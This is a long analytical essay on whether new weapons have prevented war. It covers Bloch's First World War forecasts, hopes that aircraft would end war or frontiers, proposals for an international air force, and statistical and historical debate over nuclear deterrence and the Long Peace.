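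Famine and revolution did come, but Russia's monarchy was the first to fall, in March 1917, after bread ran short in the capital. Bloch had thought Russia could withstand a long war better than its neighbors because it grew more grain than it ate. Russia had grain, but its overloaded railways could not deliver enough of it, a danger Bloch himself had raised. Revolutions followed in Germany and Austria-Hungary in late 1918, after years of hunger under a British blockade. The British and French governments survived, and they won the war with the help of tanks, aircraft, better artillery methods and American troops, although Bloch had said that no decisive war was possible.

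### Why governments fought anyway

Bloch had identified two of the reasons. One was that military writers assumed a short war and so ignored its economic effects. When a French minister, Auguste Burdeau, appointed a committee to study how France would feed itself in wartime, the army objected and the inquiry stopped. Some generals did see the economic danger, but concluded that armies had to win quickly. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German General Staff, made this argument in 1909, saying that modern economies could not stand a long war. In 1914 Germany attacked France through Belgium, hoping for victory in about six weeks.

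Bloch also complained about officers' faith in the attack. The Russian general Mikhail Dragomirov condemned Bloch's chapter on the bayonet because he believed that bayonets would always decide battles. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, Japanese infantry suffered enormous casualties but captured Russian trenches defended by machine guns, and many European officers concluded that determined troops could still break through.

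Bloch expected alliances to make a future war less thinkable by making it larger and more expensive. But in 1914 they also gave governments a reason to fight, because staying out could mean losing an ally. Germany feared losing Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally among the great powers, and France feared facing Germany without Russia.

Finally, some governments expected to be weaker later. German generals believed that Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to beat by about 1917. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a retired general, had argued in *Germany and the Next War* that France and England were determined to stop Germany's rise by any means, and that Germany had to do whatever it took to protect its interests. Bernhardi did not speak for the government, but people who think this way do not see lasting peace as an option.

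Suppose a government rates the harm from a war now at 60 and from a war in three years at 90, and sees an 80 percent chance of the later war if it waits. The expected harm from waiting is 72, so the government fights now, even though it would much rather have peace. If new weapons double the harm from either war, the figures become 120 and 144, and fighting now still looks better. Bloch showed that war would be far worse than the peace of 1899, but ministers in 1914 were comparing war with the future they feared.

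Bloch also assumed that people would dread a great war, but some looked forward to it. Bergstrom quotes a Manchester newspaper columnist who in 1898 called the risk of war "an excellent stimulant to a nation", and the naturalist W. H. Hudson, who hoped shortly before 1914 to see war purify "this peace-rotten land". It is hard to know how many people felt this way, and the ministers who decided on war mostly spoke of it as a necessity.

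### Verdicts on the weapons

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nations will disband their armies once two army corps can annihilate each other in a second (Nobel) | No such weapon existed by 1918 | Cannot be judged |
| A gun that does the work of a hundred men will make large armies unnecessary (Gatling) | No | The reverse happened |
| Machine guns make rulers slower to go to war (*New York Times*) | Unclear | Cannot be judged |
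| A great war will be a long stalemate ending in famine and revolution (Bloch) | Mostly | Partly true |
| The great powers will therefore not fight one (Bloch) | No | No clear effect |

More than 60 million men served in the First World War. Conscription and railways did more than the machine gun to make armies so large, but the gun made attacks deadlier, and generals responded by asking for more men. The leading European powers did not fight one another in Europe between 1871 and 1914, as the *New York Times* could have pointed out. But that peace began more than a decade before Maxim built his gun, and nobody can say how much the gun helped to prolong it. Fear of the ruinous war Bloch predicted may have restrained ministers in earlier crises, but it also encouraged generals to plan for a quick attack.

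Bloch could base his forecast of the fighting on firing trials, past sieges and grain statistics. He had no comparable evidence of how ministers would choose in a crisis, so he assumed they would see the war as he did. He was largely right about what the weapons would do to armies but wrong about what governments would do. Until the atomic bomb, nobody could test whether a far more terrible weapon would change governments' choices.

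## Did the airplane abolish frontiers or deter attack?

In a letter dated June 21, 1917, which appears in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected airplanes to make war futile by ruling out surprise attacks. He explained the First World War's continuation by saying that airplanes had kept either side from winning: "Both sides know exactly what the other is doing." Yet it was the greatest war in history, and he thought it would last for years unless something changed.

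### Wright's changing reasons

Wright did not conclude that the idea was wrong. He had told *Harper's* that April that if European governments had foreseen the deadlock, "they would never have entered upon the war" (quoted by HistoryNet). On this view, the airplane would prevent the next war because governments would know what to expect.

He was partly right about scouting. In September 1914 Allied airmen saw the German First Army turn southeast before it reached Paris, and the French and British attacked its exposed flank at the Marne. But the Allies still surprised the Germans at Cambrai in 1917 and Amiens in 1918, partly by moving tanks and guns at night. Trenches, machine guns and artillery did more than aircraft to cause the deadlock on the Western Front, and Ivan Bloch had predicted it before anyone had flown an airplane. In the Second World War, aircraft helped attackers. Germany,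 with bombers supporting its tanks, defeated France in six weeks in 1940. In December 1941 Japanese planes sank or damaged eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor in about two hours.

The argument also depends on the two sides having similar numbers of aircraft. In his letter, Wright blamed the stalemate on that near equality. Ten days later, a newspaper reported his view that 10,000 airplanes would end the war within ten weeks (Sunday Magazine, *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks*). The United States never had nearly that many at the front, so his prediction was never tested. But if air superiority wins wars, airplanes discourage war only while neither side has it, and each side has a reason to build more.

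Wright gave other reasons at other times. *Flying Machines and the War* (Kelly, 1915) reported Wright's view that the airplane would prevent war by making its cost prohibitive. *The Wright Trilogy* (Brewer, 1944) quotes at length a second interview with the same journalist, from November 1943, in which Wright said the brothers had hoped governments would fear bombs. They had "particularly believed" that war would become less likely once airplanes could promptly bomb the buildings where a country's rulers sat.

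That may be partly hindsight. In 1917 Wright's argument relied on scouting and stalemate, and in a letter that August, quoted in MAYDAY Magazine, he said he had "never been a strong advocate of bombing from aeroplanes". In 1908 and 1909 the brothers wrote mostly about the pleasure of flying, and Wilbur thought in 1909 that the machine's eventual use was "probably what we can least predict at the present". But the French Peace Society did see the airplane as an instrument of peace, and gave the brothers medals for it.

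### The air above a frontier

A different hope was that flight would make frontiers meaningless. In an 1864 letter to the balloonist Nadar, Victor Hugo wrote that flying machines would abolish frontiers everywhere, and armies with them. George Orwell was still rebutting this idea in 1945. The reasoning was that airplanes could fly over the rivers, walls and customs posts that stop people on the ground, so governments would lose control of who and what crossed their borders, and people would get used to living without borders.

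Governments responded by extending their frontiers upward. Before the First World War, lawyers disagreed about whether the air should be open to everyone, like the high seas, or belong to the country below, and a conference in Paris in 1910 failed to settle the question. Delegates took it up again in 1919. According to RBC's *Flying the World* (1994), a bank newsletter, making the air as free as the seas would have left countries with no control over what foreigners did above them. After four years of air raids, few governments wanted that, and the resulting convention gave each state sovereignty over its own air.

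Governments had a chance to reconsider national control of airspace in 1944, when the Allies and neutral countries met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the war. In *Wings for Peace*, Zaidi (2021) finds national interests on both sides of the debate. British internationalists wanted a powerful international body to manage the world's air routes, which would also have slowed the spread of American airlines. Most American internationalists sided with their own aviation industry and argued that such a global business needed very little regulation. The first article of the Chicago Convention recognizes each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Scheduled airlines need a state's permission to fly into or over that territory.

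Air travel has made it much easier to reach a frontier, which for most passengers is now a passport desk at an airport. Where European countries stopped checking passports, they did so under the Schengen agreement of 1985 and later treaties. Aircraft did weaken the protection that frontiers gave. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in July 1934 that "the old frontiers are gone," meaning that Britain now had to think of its defense as starting at the Rhine.

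### Fear of the bomber

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin said that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) traces this fear to the theory of the "knock-out blow", which P. R. C. Groves, a retired air officer, popularized in *The Times* in 1922. Groves held that the next war would begin with thousands of bombers attacking the great cities at once with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas. He thought nobody could stop them, civilian morale would collapse, and the government would surrender within days or weeks. Some people expected millions of casualties.

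If everyone believed this, perhaps nobody would dare to start a war. But the belief also gives a frightened government a reason to attack first, because the war might be over before the other side could reply. Baldwin did not trust fear to keep the peace, and in the same speech he spoke favorably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces.

Fear of bombing restrained the governments that already wanted peace. In September 1938 Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the British cabinet that, as he flew home up the Thames from a meeting with Adolf Hitler, he had imagined a German bomber flying the same course. A week later, at Munich, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Fear of bombing was one of several reasons, and it delayed the war by a year at most. It did not stop Hitler from invading Poland in 1939, or Britain and France from declaring war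 in response.

German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war, far fewer than people had feared. Allied bombing killed many more. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry, put the dead at 305,000 or more in Germany and about 330,000 in Japan, including the victims of the two atomic bombs. Several later estimates are higher. Conventional bombing did not make any of the three governments surrender in the way Groves had described. The fact that bombs could now reach politicians did not help much either. When German bombs destroyed the House of Commons chamber in May 1941, members met elsewhere.

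The threat of retaliation probably helped deter one kind of air attack. Both sides had stocks of poison gas, but neither dropped it on European cities.

Wright told Kelly in 1943 that the brothers had not foreseen "the amount of punishment human beings seem able to endure". He said it had never occurred to them that people would suffer year after year for a fanatical leader without mass protest. He did not regret the invention, and compared the airplane to fire, which does terrible damage but is still worth having. In another letter that MAYDAY Magazine quotes, from August 1946, he wondered whether even the airplane and the atomic bomb together could end war.

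### An air force for the League

Others argued that aircraft would keep the peace if governments handed their bombers over to an international police force. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi 2021) describes the most ambitious version of this proposal, which people discussed around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. States would keep only light aircraft. Bombers and large airliners would go to the League of Nations, the peace organization founded in 1920, which would run its own air force and airline.

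The airliners mattered because they could be fitted with bomb racks and used as bombers. If governments scrapped their air forces, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the French proposed that international unions of states own every transport aircraft above a weight still to be decided. International companies would fly the routes with pilots from all the member countries, and the League could requisition the planes at any time. The French said that all the difficulties "can easily be surmounted".

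The plan came with a larger one from André Tardieu, the French war minister. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reports that he also offered the League heavy bombers, the largest warships and long-range artillery, if other countries did the same.

In Britain the idea went back to 1922, when the Conservative politician Lord Robert Cecil proposed that League members earmark aircraft to crush anyone who launched a sudden air attack. In 1927 the psychologist William McDougall proposed that states disband their air forces and rely on a small international one, which "might initiate an era of universal peace". Holman thinks this was perhaps the first full proposal of its kind.

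Philip Noel Baker, a scholar of international relations, published the most influential British plan for an international air force in 1934. Its thousand aircraft would cost £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe was spending on its air forces. The bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no great power could seize them. Noel Baker wanted the force to have only fighters, because bombing cities would make the conflict more bitter. He thought fighters would easily beat airliners converted into bombers. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, was willing to let the force bomb ports and dams.

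A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin proposed that a single company, World Airways, own all the world's aircraft. The public would buy its shares at post offices. The company could not insure its planes against war, so ordinary shareholders would lose money if war broke out anywhere.

The idea of an international air police force had wide support. The Labour Party put it in its 1935 manifesto, and Norman Angell favored it. Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, a society that the former Liberal politician David Davies had founded in 1932 to campaign for an international police force. Zaidi's chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) argues that pride as well as fear moved British supporters, since the plans reflected national enthusiasm for aviation and Britain's strength in the air. Britain had been using aircraft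 to control parts of its empire cheaply, and Clement Attlee, later prime minister, thought an international force could take over that job. The communist journalist Tom Wintringham replied that only people from comfortable suburbs would assume that police are benevolent.

### Why governments refused

Time reported that the Germans at Geneva asked where the disarmament was in Tardieu's plan and called it "a beautiful fable lacking a moral". Germany had lost its air force after the war and wanted equality, but the French plan would have enforced the existing order instead. The Germans had some reason to be suspicious. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archives to support the view that the plan's authors "did not mean to disarm at all".

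The United States, which was not in the League, objected on other grounds. When the British delegate Anthony Eden argued in February 1933 for international control of civil aviation, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made it neither feasible nor desirable, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report from the conference. Germany left the conference that October. By June 1935 Eden saw no useful purpose in pressing for new talks, as he told Parliament (Hansard, 1935).

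In 1928 J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the British Air Ministry, had pointed out the problem behind these quarrels. An authority with the only air force in Europe would be a government over governments, so Europe would have to unite before it could create such an authority. The pacifist Helena Swanwick added that the force might provoke a war, because a state that expected the League to rule against it would have a reason to strike first.

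The plans revived during the Second World War, and Spaight came to support an alliance that would use bombers to stop aggressors. Zaidi (2021), in *Air Power for a United Nations*, describes how some American backers wanted a strong United Nations and others wanted work for the enlarged aircraft industry. Article 45 of the UN Charter provides only for national air force units kept ready for joint action. The great powers never agreed on how large the combined forces should be, and no UN air force formed. After August 1945, many of the campaigners turned to the international control of atomic energy. National air forces later fought with UN approval in Korea and against Iraq, but under American command.

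### Scoring a claim that nobody tested

| Claim | Did it happen? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft will rule out surprise and so stop wars between equals (Wright) | No | No clear effect |
| Air travel will make frontiers meaningless | No | No clear effect |
| Fear of bombing will deter governments from war | No | The reverse happened |
| An international air force will keep the peace | Nobody created one | Cannot be judged |

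Aircraft exposed some surprise attacks and made others possible, and there is no good evidence that they changed how often countries of similar strength fought. The prediction that fear of bombing would prevent war failed worst, because war came anyway and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in it. Defenders of bombing argue that it shortened the war, which would offset some of those deaths but would not make the prediction correct.

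The prediction that an international air force would bring peace is harder to count because it was conditional. Suppose ten people each predict that some invention will bring peace. Six attach no condition, and they are wrong. The other four say that peace will come if governments sign a treaty, and governments never sign. The inventions brought peace in none of the ten cases, and leaving out the four conditional predictions would hide the fact that treaties like these tend not to get signed. But those four predictions don't show whether such a treaty would work, because none was signed.

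A forecast therefore needs both the chance that governments will sign a treaty and the chance that a signed treaty will bring peace. If these are 10 percent and 50 percent, the chance of peace by this route is 5 percent. The history of the international air force is evidence about whether governments will sign. They rejected a strong version in the 1930s and could not carry out a weaker one after 1945, when they had just seen what bombers could do.

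The condition attached to a prediction can also account for most of the predicted peace. McDougall wrote that resistance would be hopeless if the international air force were the only one in existence. That is probably true, but states that trusted one another enough to give up their own air forces would already have been unlikely to fight. If peace had followed, the airplane would have been only part of the reason. Noel Baker worked out the cost and even the underground hangars, but had much less to say about how to persuade rival powers to agree. George Orwell made the same complaint about H. G. Wells, who was still calling for world control of the air in 1941: "The whole question is how we are to get it."

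## Have nuclear weapons kept the great powers at peace?

Alfred Nobel wished for a weapon so terrible that it would make war impossible. In August 1945 the United States destroyed most of Hiroshima and much of Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each, and four years later the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb too. No two great powers have fought a full-scale war since the Korean War ended in 1953. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this absence of war the Long Peace, and it is the best evidence that a technology can prevent war. Scholars disagree about how unusual such a long gap is and how much of it nuclear weapons explain.

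### What people predicted in 1945 and 1946

The philosopher Bertrand Russell began an article about Hiroshima three days after the attack, and learned of Nagasaki while writing it. "Either war or civilization must end," he wrote in the article, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre has put online. He argued that ending war would require an international authority that controlled all the world's uranium and had the sole power to make bombs. Its armed forces would then be irresistible, and "wars would cease". But Russell thought the idea Utopian, because the United States and Russia would each insist on keeping the means to exterminate the other. His remaining hope was that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to impose peace on the rest.

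The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), which appeared on the same day as Russell's article, called for a conference to set up a world government. Governments had signed the United Nations Charter less than two months earlier, but the magazine already considered it obsolete because one country with the bomb could terrorize all the others. It described the choice as "one world or none". Russell and The Nation were both saying what had to happen, which is easy to mistake for a forecast.

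In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in its use, beginning with the uranium mines, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, so the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls later. That would have required the Americans to give up their advantage before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could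 not go ahead without Soviet consent.

David Lilienthal helped write the report that Baruch's plan drew on, then became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In February 1963, a few months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, he told an audience at Princeton that "we have been following a myth", an "illusion about the Atom". Zaidi opens *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) with this admission. The myth, roughly, was that such a revolutionary weapon needed an equally revolutionary political solution. The Nation had made that argument in 1945.

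Governments later agreed to the much more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons while five kept theirs. Nine countries have them now, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The treaty was easier to sign than Baruch's plan because it did not require the strongest countries to give up their bombs first.

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, made the prediction that has held up best. In one 1946 essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014), he made fun of commentators who assumed that modern man must be "obsolete or fully ripe for the millennium". In another, *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he denied that the bomb "by its mere existence" made war impossible. He wrote that the conditions of modern war should have been a sufficient deterrent before 1939, but had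 not been. The bomb would encourage aggression if a country could use it without fear of retaliation, but it would be "a powerful inhibition to aggression" if every likely attacker expected to have it used against them. Brodie argued that the main purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, now had to be to avert them. His prediction was conditional, like Baruch's, but a country could meet much of the condition by itself.

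### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government values what it could win by attacking at 10 and its cities at 1,000. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of losing the cities to retaliation is below 1 percent. That is why Brodie thought an uncertain threat could still deter. He wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact," meaning that the attacker only had to believe there was a good chance of retaliation.

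The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called atomic bombs weapons of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie answered that surprise is of little use to an attacker whose own cities will burn a few hours or days later. To retaliate, the victim needs weapons that can survive an attack, which strategists now call a second-strike force. Brodie wanted to scatter bombs and aircraft over many remote bases, underground where possible, under a commander who could act even if the government had been killed. The nuclear powers later put missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find. Having more bombs than the enemy makes little difference, because if a country has 400 warheads and an attacker destroys 95 percent of them, the remaining 20 can still destroy 20 cities.

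Ivan Bloch had also argued that war would be ruinous, yet the great powers fought in 1914, partly because their ministers feared a worse war later. More destructive weapons remove that motive only if they also make the later war less likely. Suppose a war now would do 6,000 units of harm and a war in three years would do 9,000. If both governments expect deterrence to hold, and the chance of the later war is only 5 percent, the expected harm of waiting is 450 units, far less than the harm of attacking now. Deterrence therefore depends partly on each government believing that the other is deterred. It was far from obvious that both would believe this while only the United States had the bomb. Russell told a correspondent in September 1945 that a preventive war was the only way to save the world, though he said he would never advocate one.

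A stable balance between nuclear forces may also make smaller wars safer to start. If neither side would ever use its nuclear weapons first, each can attack with conventional forces without much fear of a nuclear reply. Glenn Snyder set out this argument in the 1960s, and scholars call it the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models the same trade-off and finds that an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Brodie had doubted in 1946 that there was much room for such wars, because he could not see why fear of the bomb would stop governments from using it but not from going to war. Robert Jervis, another deterrence theorist, also concluded that an attacker could never be sure of keeping a small war under control.

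How much room nuclear weapons leave for conventional war depends on how much force the attacker needs. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) starts from a model by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which using more conventional force makes victory more likely but also raises the risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can take advantage of this by starting a small fight, because its stronger enemy will hesitate to bring in the forces that would win it. *Threading the Needle* (2025) concludes that limited conventional attacks on nuclear states should rarely succeed, because the attacker has to win while holding back.

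During the Cold War, neither NATO nor the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact trusted nuclear weapons to prevent a conventional attack. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that both spent enormous sums every year preparing for one. Their conventional forces make it harder to credit the bomb with the peace in Europe, because they would have inflicted heavy losses on an invader even without it.

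### How surprising is the Long Peace?

The answer depends on how often great powers used to fight. If their wars broke out at random, on average once every 25 years, the chance of a year without a new one would be about 96 percent, and the chance of 73 such years in a row, from 1953 to 2026, would be about 5 percent. If the average were once every 50 years, the chance of 73 years without a new war would be about 23 percent.

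Published estimates differ even more than that. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), used the frequency of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as a baseline. At that rate, the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one such war, in Korea, was about one in a thousand. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), put the chance of seven decades of peace at 24 percent. Both relied mainly on Jack Levy's list of wars, but they seem to have counted different kinds of war. Levy's list has more than 60 wars with a great power on each side, or about one every seven or eight years. Braumoeller counted only wars that drew in the great powers generally, about two in a century. At that rate, it would take some 150 years of peace to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard.

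Pinker's baseline makes the Long Peace look more surprising than it is, because great powers fought one another constantly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries but much less often by the nineteenth, before nuclear weapons existed. They went almost forty years without such a war after 1815 and 43 years after 1871. *The Long Peace* (2003) found that stretches of 42 peaceful years occurred slightly more than 30 percent of the time over eighteen decades. That was a good argument against finding the Long Peace surprising when it had lasted 42 years, but it is weaker after 73. People have also been wrong about such gaps before. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle, quoted in *Forecasting* (2020), wrote in the 1850s that Britain's nearly forty years of peace, "a circumstance unparalleled", showed clearly that wars had been dying out.

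The peace since 1953 is evidence that great-power war became less likely, and its strength depends on how often such wars came before. Suppose the risk fell so far that 73 years without one were almost certain. That peace is then about four times as probable as it would be if such wars still came every 50 years on average, and about twenty times as probable as if they came every 25. These likelihood ratios are the same whether the bomb or something else reduced the risk. Someone who in 1953 thought it equally likely that the risk had almost vanished or stayed the same should now be about 81 percent confident that it had almost vanished if the old rate was one war in 50 years, and 95 percent if it was one in 25.

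### Tests that use all wars

Other researchers have looked for a change in war generally, which gives them more cases. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, restates a 2018 study of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Clauset counted a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which puts it in the top quarter. Large wars began about once every six years up to 1939, and about once every thirteen years after that. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the date of every war but drawing its size at random from the list of real sizes. In 62 percent of them, at least one 64-year stretch was as quiet as 1940 to 2003, or quieter. The quiet would have to last about another century to be strong evidence that anything had changed. If nothing has changed, the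 chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years is about 43 percent.

Clauset's test is demanding. If large wars had kept starting at the rate of 1823 to 1939, about ten would have started in the next 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer was only about 6 percent. Clauset's figure is much higher, mainly because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. That correction is fair if people noticed the Long Peace only because it was quiet, but less fair if the atomic bomb gave them a reason in advance to expect a change around 1945, as Brodie's essay argued.

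Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictators. A few enormous conflicts account for so many of the deaths that the recorded average is misleading. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average for the largest conflicts is about twice as high, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet. To look for trends, they used only the years since 1500, which have better records. The gaps between large conflicts resembled those between random accidents that happen at a steady rate. They concluded that there may be a good theory of why the future will be more peaceful, but that the statistics do not support one.

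Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from two centuries of Correlates of War data, testing several measures of how often states fight and how deadly their wars are. The only decline he found was in how often conflicts started after the Cold War ended. Small wars were as likely as ever to become huge ones. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimated that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, the chance that one of them will kill more than 1 percent of the world's population in battle is about 13 percent. A review at ISSF notes that his book allows for some exceptions to the lack of change, such as the "island of peace" in Western Europe since 1945. A review on PRIO's website accepts much of what he says about how often wars start, but calls the case that their sizes have not changed "weak and confused". Failing to detect a difference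 between two periods is weak evidence that they are the same, particularly when each has only a few large wars.

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel, makes the best recent case for a decline in war. They point out that before about 1920, the Correlates of War dataset counts a war as interstate only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. Its list of interstate wars therefore has none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. They instead used Project Mars, a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that after 1950 such wars began much less often and the larger ones also became rarer. Counting deaths relative to world population strengthens the result, as Spagat and van Weezel had already argued in *On the decline of war*.

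Spagat and colleagues connect the change to the Korean War, from which both sides learned that trying to overturn the other's position by force was very risky. The timing is also consistent with an effect of nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949. But many of the wars that Project Mars adds are colonial conquests, which European governments stopped fighting for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons. The end of empire therefore probably explains part of the decline.

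None of the four sets of statistics provides much evidence about deterrence between nuclear states. Vietnam and the Iran-Iraq War were both large, but neither involved direct fighting between two nuclear states. If nuclear weapons had prevented two wars between the United States and the Soviet Union, they could have saved tens of millions of lives while making almost no difference to a list of 95 or 565 wars.

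### Studies of pairs of nuclear states

A more direct approach is to compare pairs of nuclear-armed states with other pairs. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war fall steeply when both states have nuclear weapons, but that such pairs take more risks in minor disputes. It also found that disputes and war are both more likely when only one state has them. But a later reanalysis, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015), found that pairs of nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor more likely to have minor conflicts.

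Bell and Miller note that the earlier work implied that two nuclear states are some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. A number that large usually means that the statistical model has failed. If one group in the data has no wars, the best estimate of the protective effect is infinite, and the software stops at a huge but meaningless figure. Counting a single war in that group can change the result completely. The obvious candidate is the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, which barely passed the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths for a war.

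The evidence for deterrence also depends on which states the nuclear powers are compared with. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, observed for a total of 1,115 years, compared with more than 500,000 years for pairs with no nuclear weapons. Most of the non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight, and some nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. If comparable rivals without the bomb would go to war once every 200 years, about five or six wars should have broken out in those 1,115 years, and having only one would be evidence of deterrence. If they would fight only once every 1,000 years, about one war would be expected even without deterrence.

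Bailo and Goldsmith dealt with this by building an artificial comparison for each of three pairs of states: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They combined other pairs, weighted so that together they resembled the real pair before both states had nuclear weapons, and then compared what happened afterward. Only one of the three pairs had more conventional conflict than its artificial comparison, which is limited support for the stability–instability paradox. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data, allowing for differences between pairs, and found a robust deterrent effect.

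Some of the conflict between nuclear powers may have become indirect. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. For example, the Americans armed the Afghans who fought Soviet troops in the 1980s, and the Soviets armed North Vietnam. It is hard to tell how much of this correlation the bomb caused, since bitter rivals are also more likely to build bombs.

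Together, these studies are mild evidence that nuclear deterrence works. They agree more on whether nuclear weapons limit violence during a crisis than on whether these weapons prevent crises. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from serious violence, but nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

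### Would there have been peace without the bomb?

The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to peace between the great powers. The Second World War had been terrible enough to frighten anyone who remembered it, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both emerged with most of what they wanted. Soviet leaders hoped to spread communism through revolutions rather than by invading Western Europe. Mueller compared the bomb's effect to the difference between jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and from a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who wants to live will avoid both. He also thinks that war has been going out of fashion for a century, as slavery and dueling did, because more and more people consider it stupid.

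Brodie had in effect answered part of Mueller's argument in 1946. He thought people hated war more deeply and widely in the 1930s than in any earlier era, yet that did not stop Hitler. Jervis replied to Mueller that a leader could still hope to win a conventional war quickly, or at least to come out better off than the loser. A nuclear war could destroy even the winner's cities in an afternoon. Leaders who think a conventional war might do them little harm may well start one, as several did in 1914 and 1939.

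Mueller's argument is strongest for Western Europe, where France and Germany became close allies. Deterrence between them can hardly be the reason, since Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own. The argument is weaker for the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, when both superpowers had troops on alert and a great deal at stake. During the Cuban crisis, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev both spoke constantly about nuclear war and made concessions to avoid it. But the crisis began because Khrushchev had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, so nuclear weapons also helped create the danger.

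### India, Pakistan and Ukraine

India and Pakistan are the best test outside the Cold War, because they fought three wars, in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, before either had a usable arsenal. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove most of them out by July 1999, but did not send its own troops across the line.

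Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint at Kargil. The Indian army chief at the time said the government held back because it wanted international support. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, and others think fear of Pakistan's bomb explains it better. Pakistan's operation looks like a weaker country using the bomb as a shield, but *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes this. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that nobody has good evidence of what the decision makers were thinking.

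India and Pakistan most recently fought in 2025. In April gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 fired missiles at what it said were militant bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries attacked each other with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery, and India hit air bases deep inside Pakistan. They agreed to a ceasefire on May 10, after dozens of people had died. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists earlier crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016 and 2019, and says deterrence helped prevent full-scale war.

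That seems right, but the trend is worrying. India sent soldiers a short way across the Line of Control in Kashmir in 2016, bombed a single site in Pakistan proper in 2019, and attacked targets across the country in 2025. Each government may be learning that it can go a little further than last time, and neither knows at what point the other would use a nuclear weapon. There is also reason to be cautious about crediting nuclear weapons with the 27 years of peace between the wars of 1971 and 1999, since Pakistan had no bomb for much of that time.

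The war in Ukraine shows the limits of nuclear deterrence more clearly. Nuclear weapons did not prevent a great power from invading a neighbor that had none. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia and others that they would respect its borders. Russia's arsenal also did not stop Ukrainian troops from capturing part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Similarly, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons.

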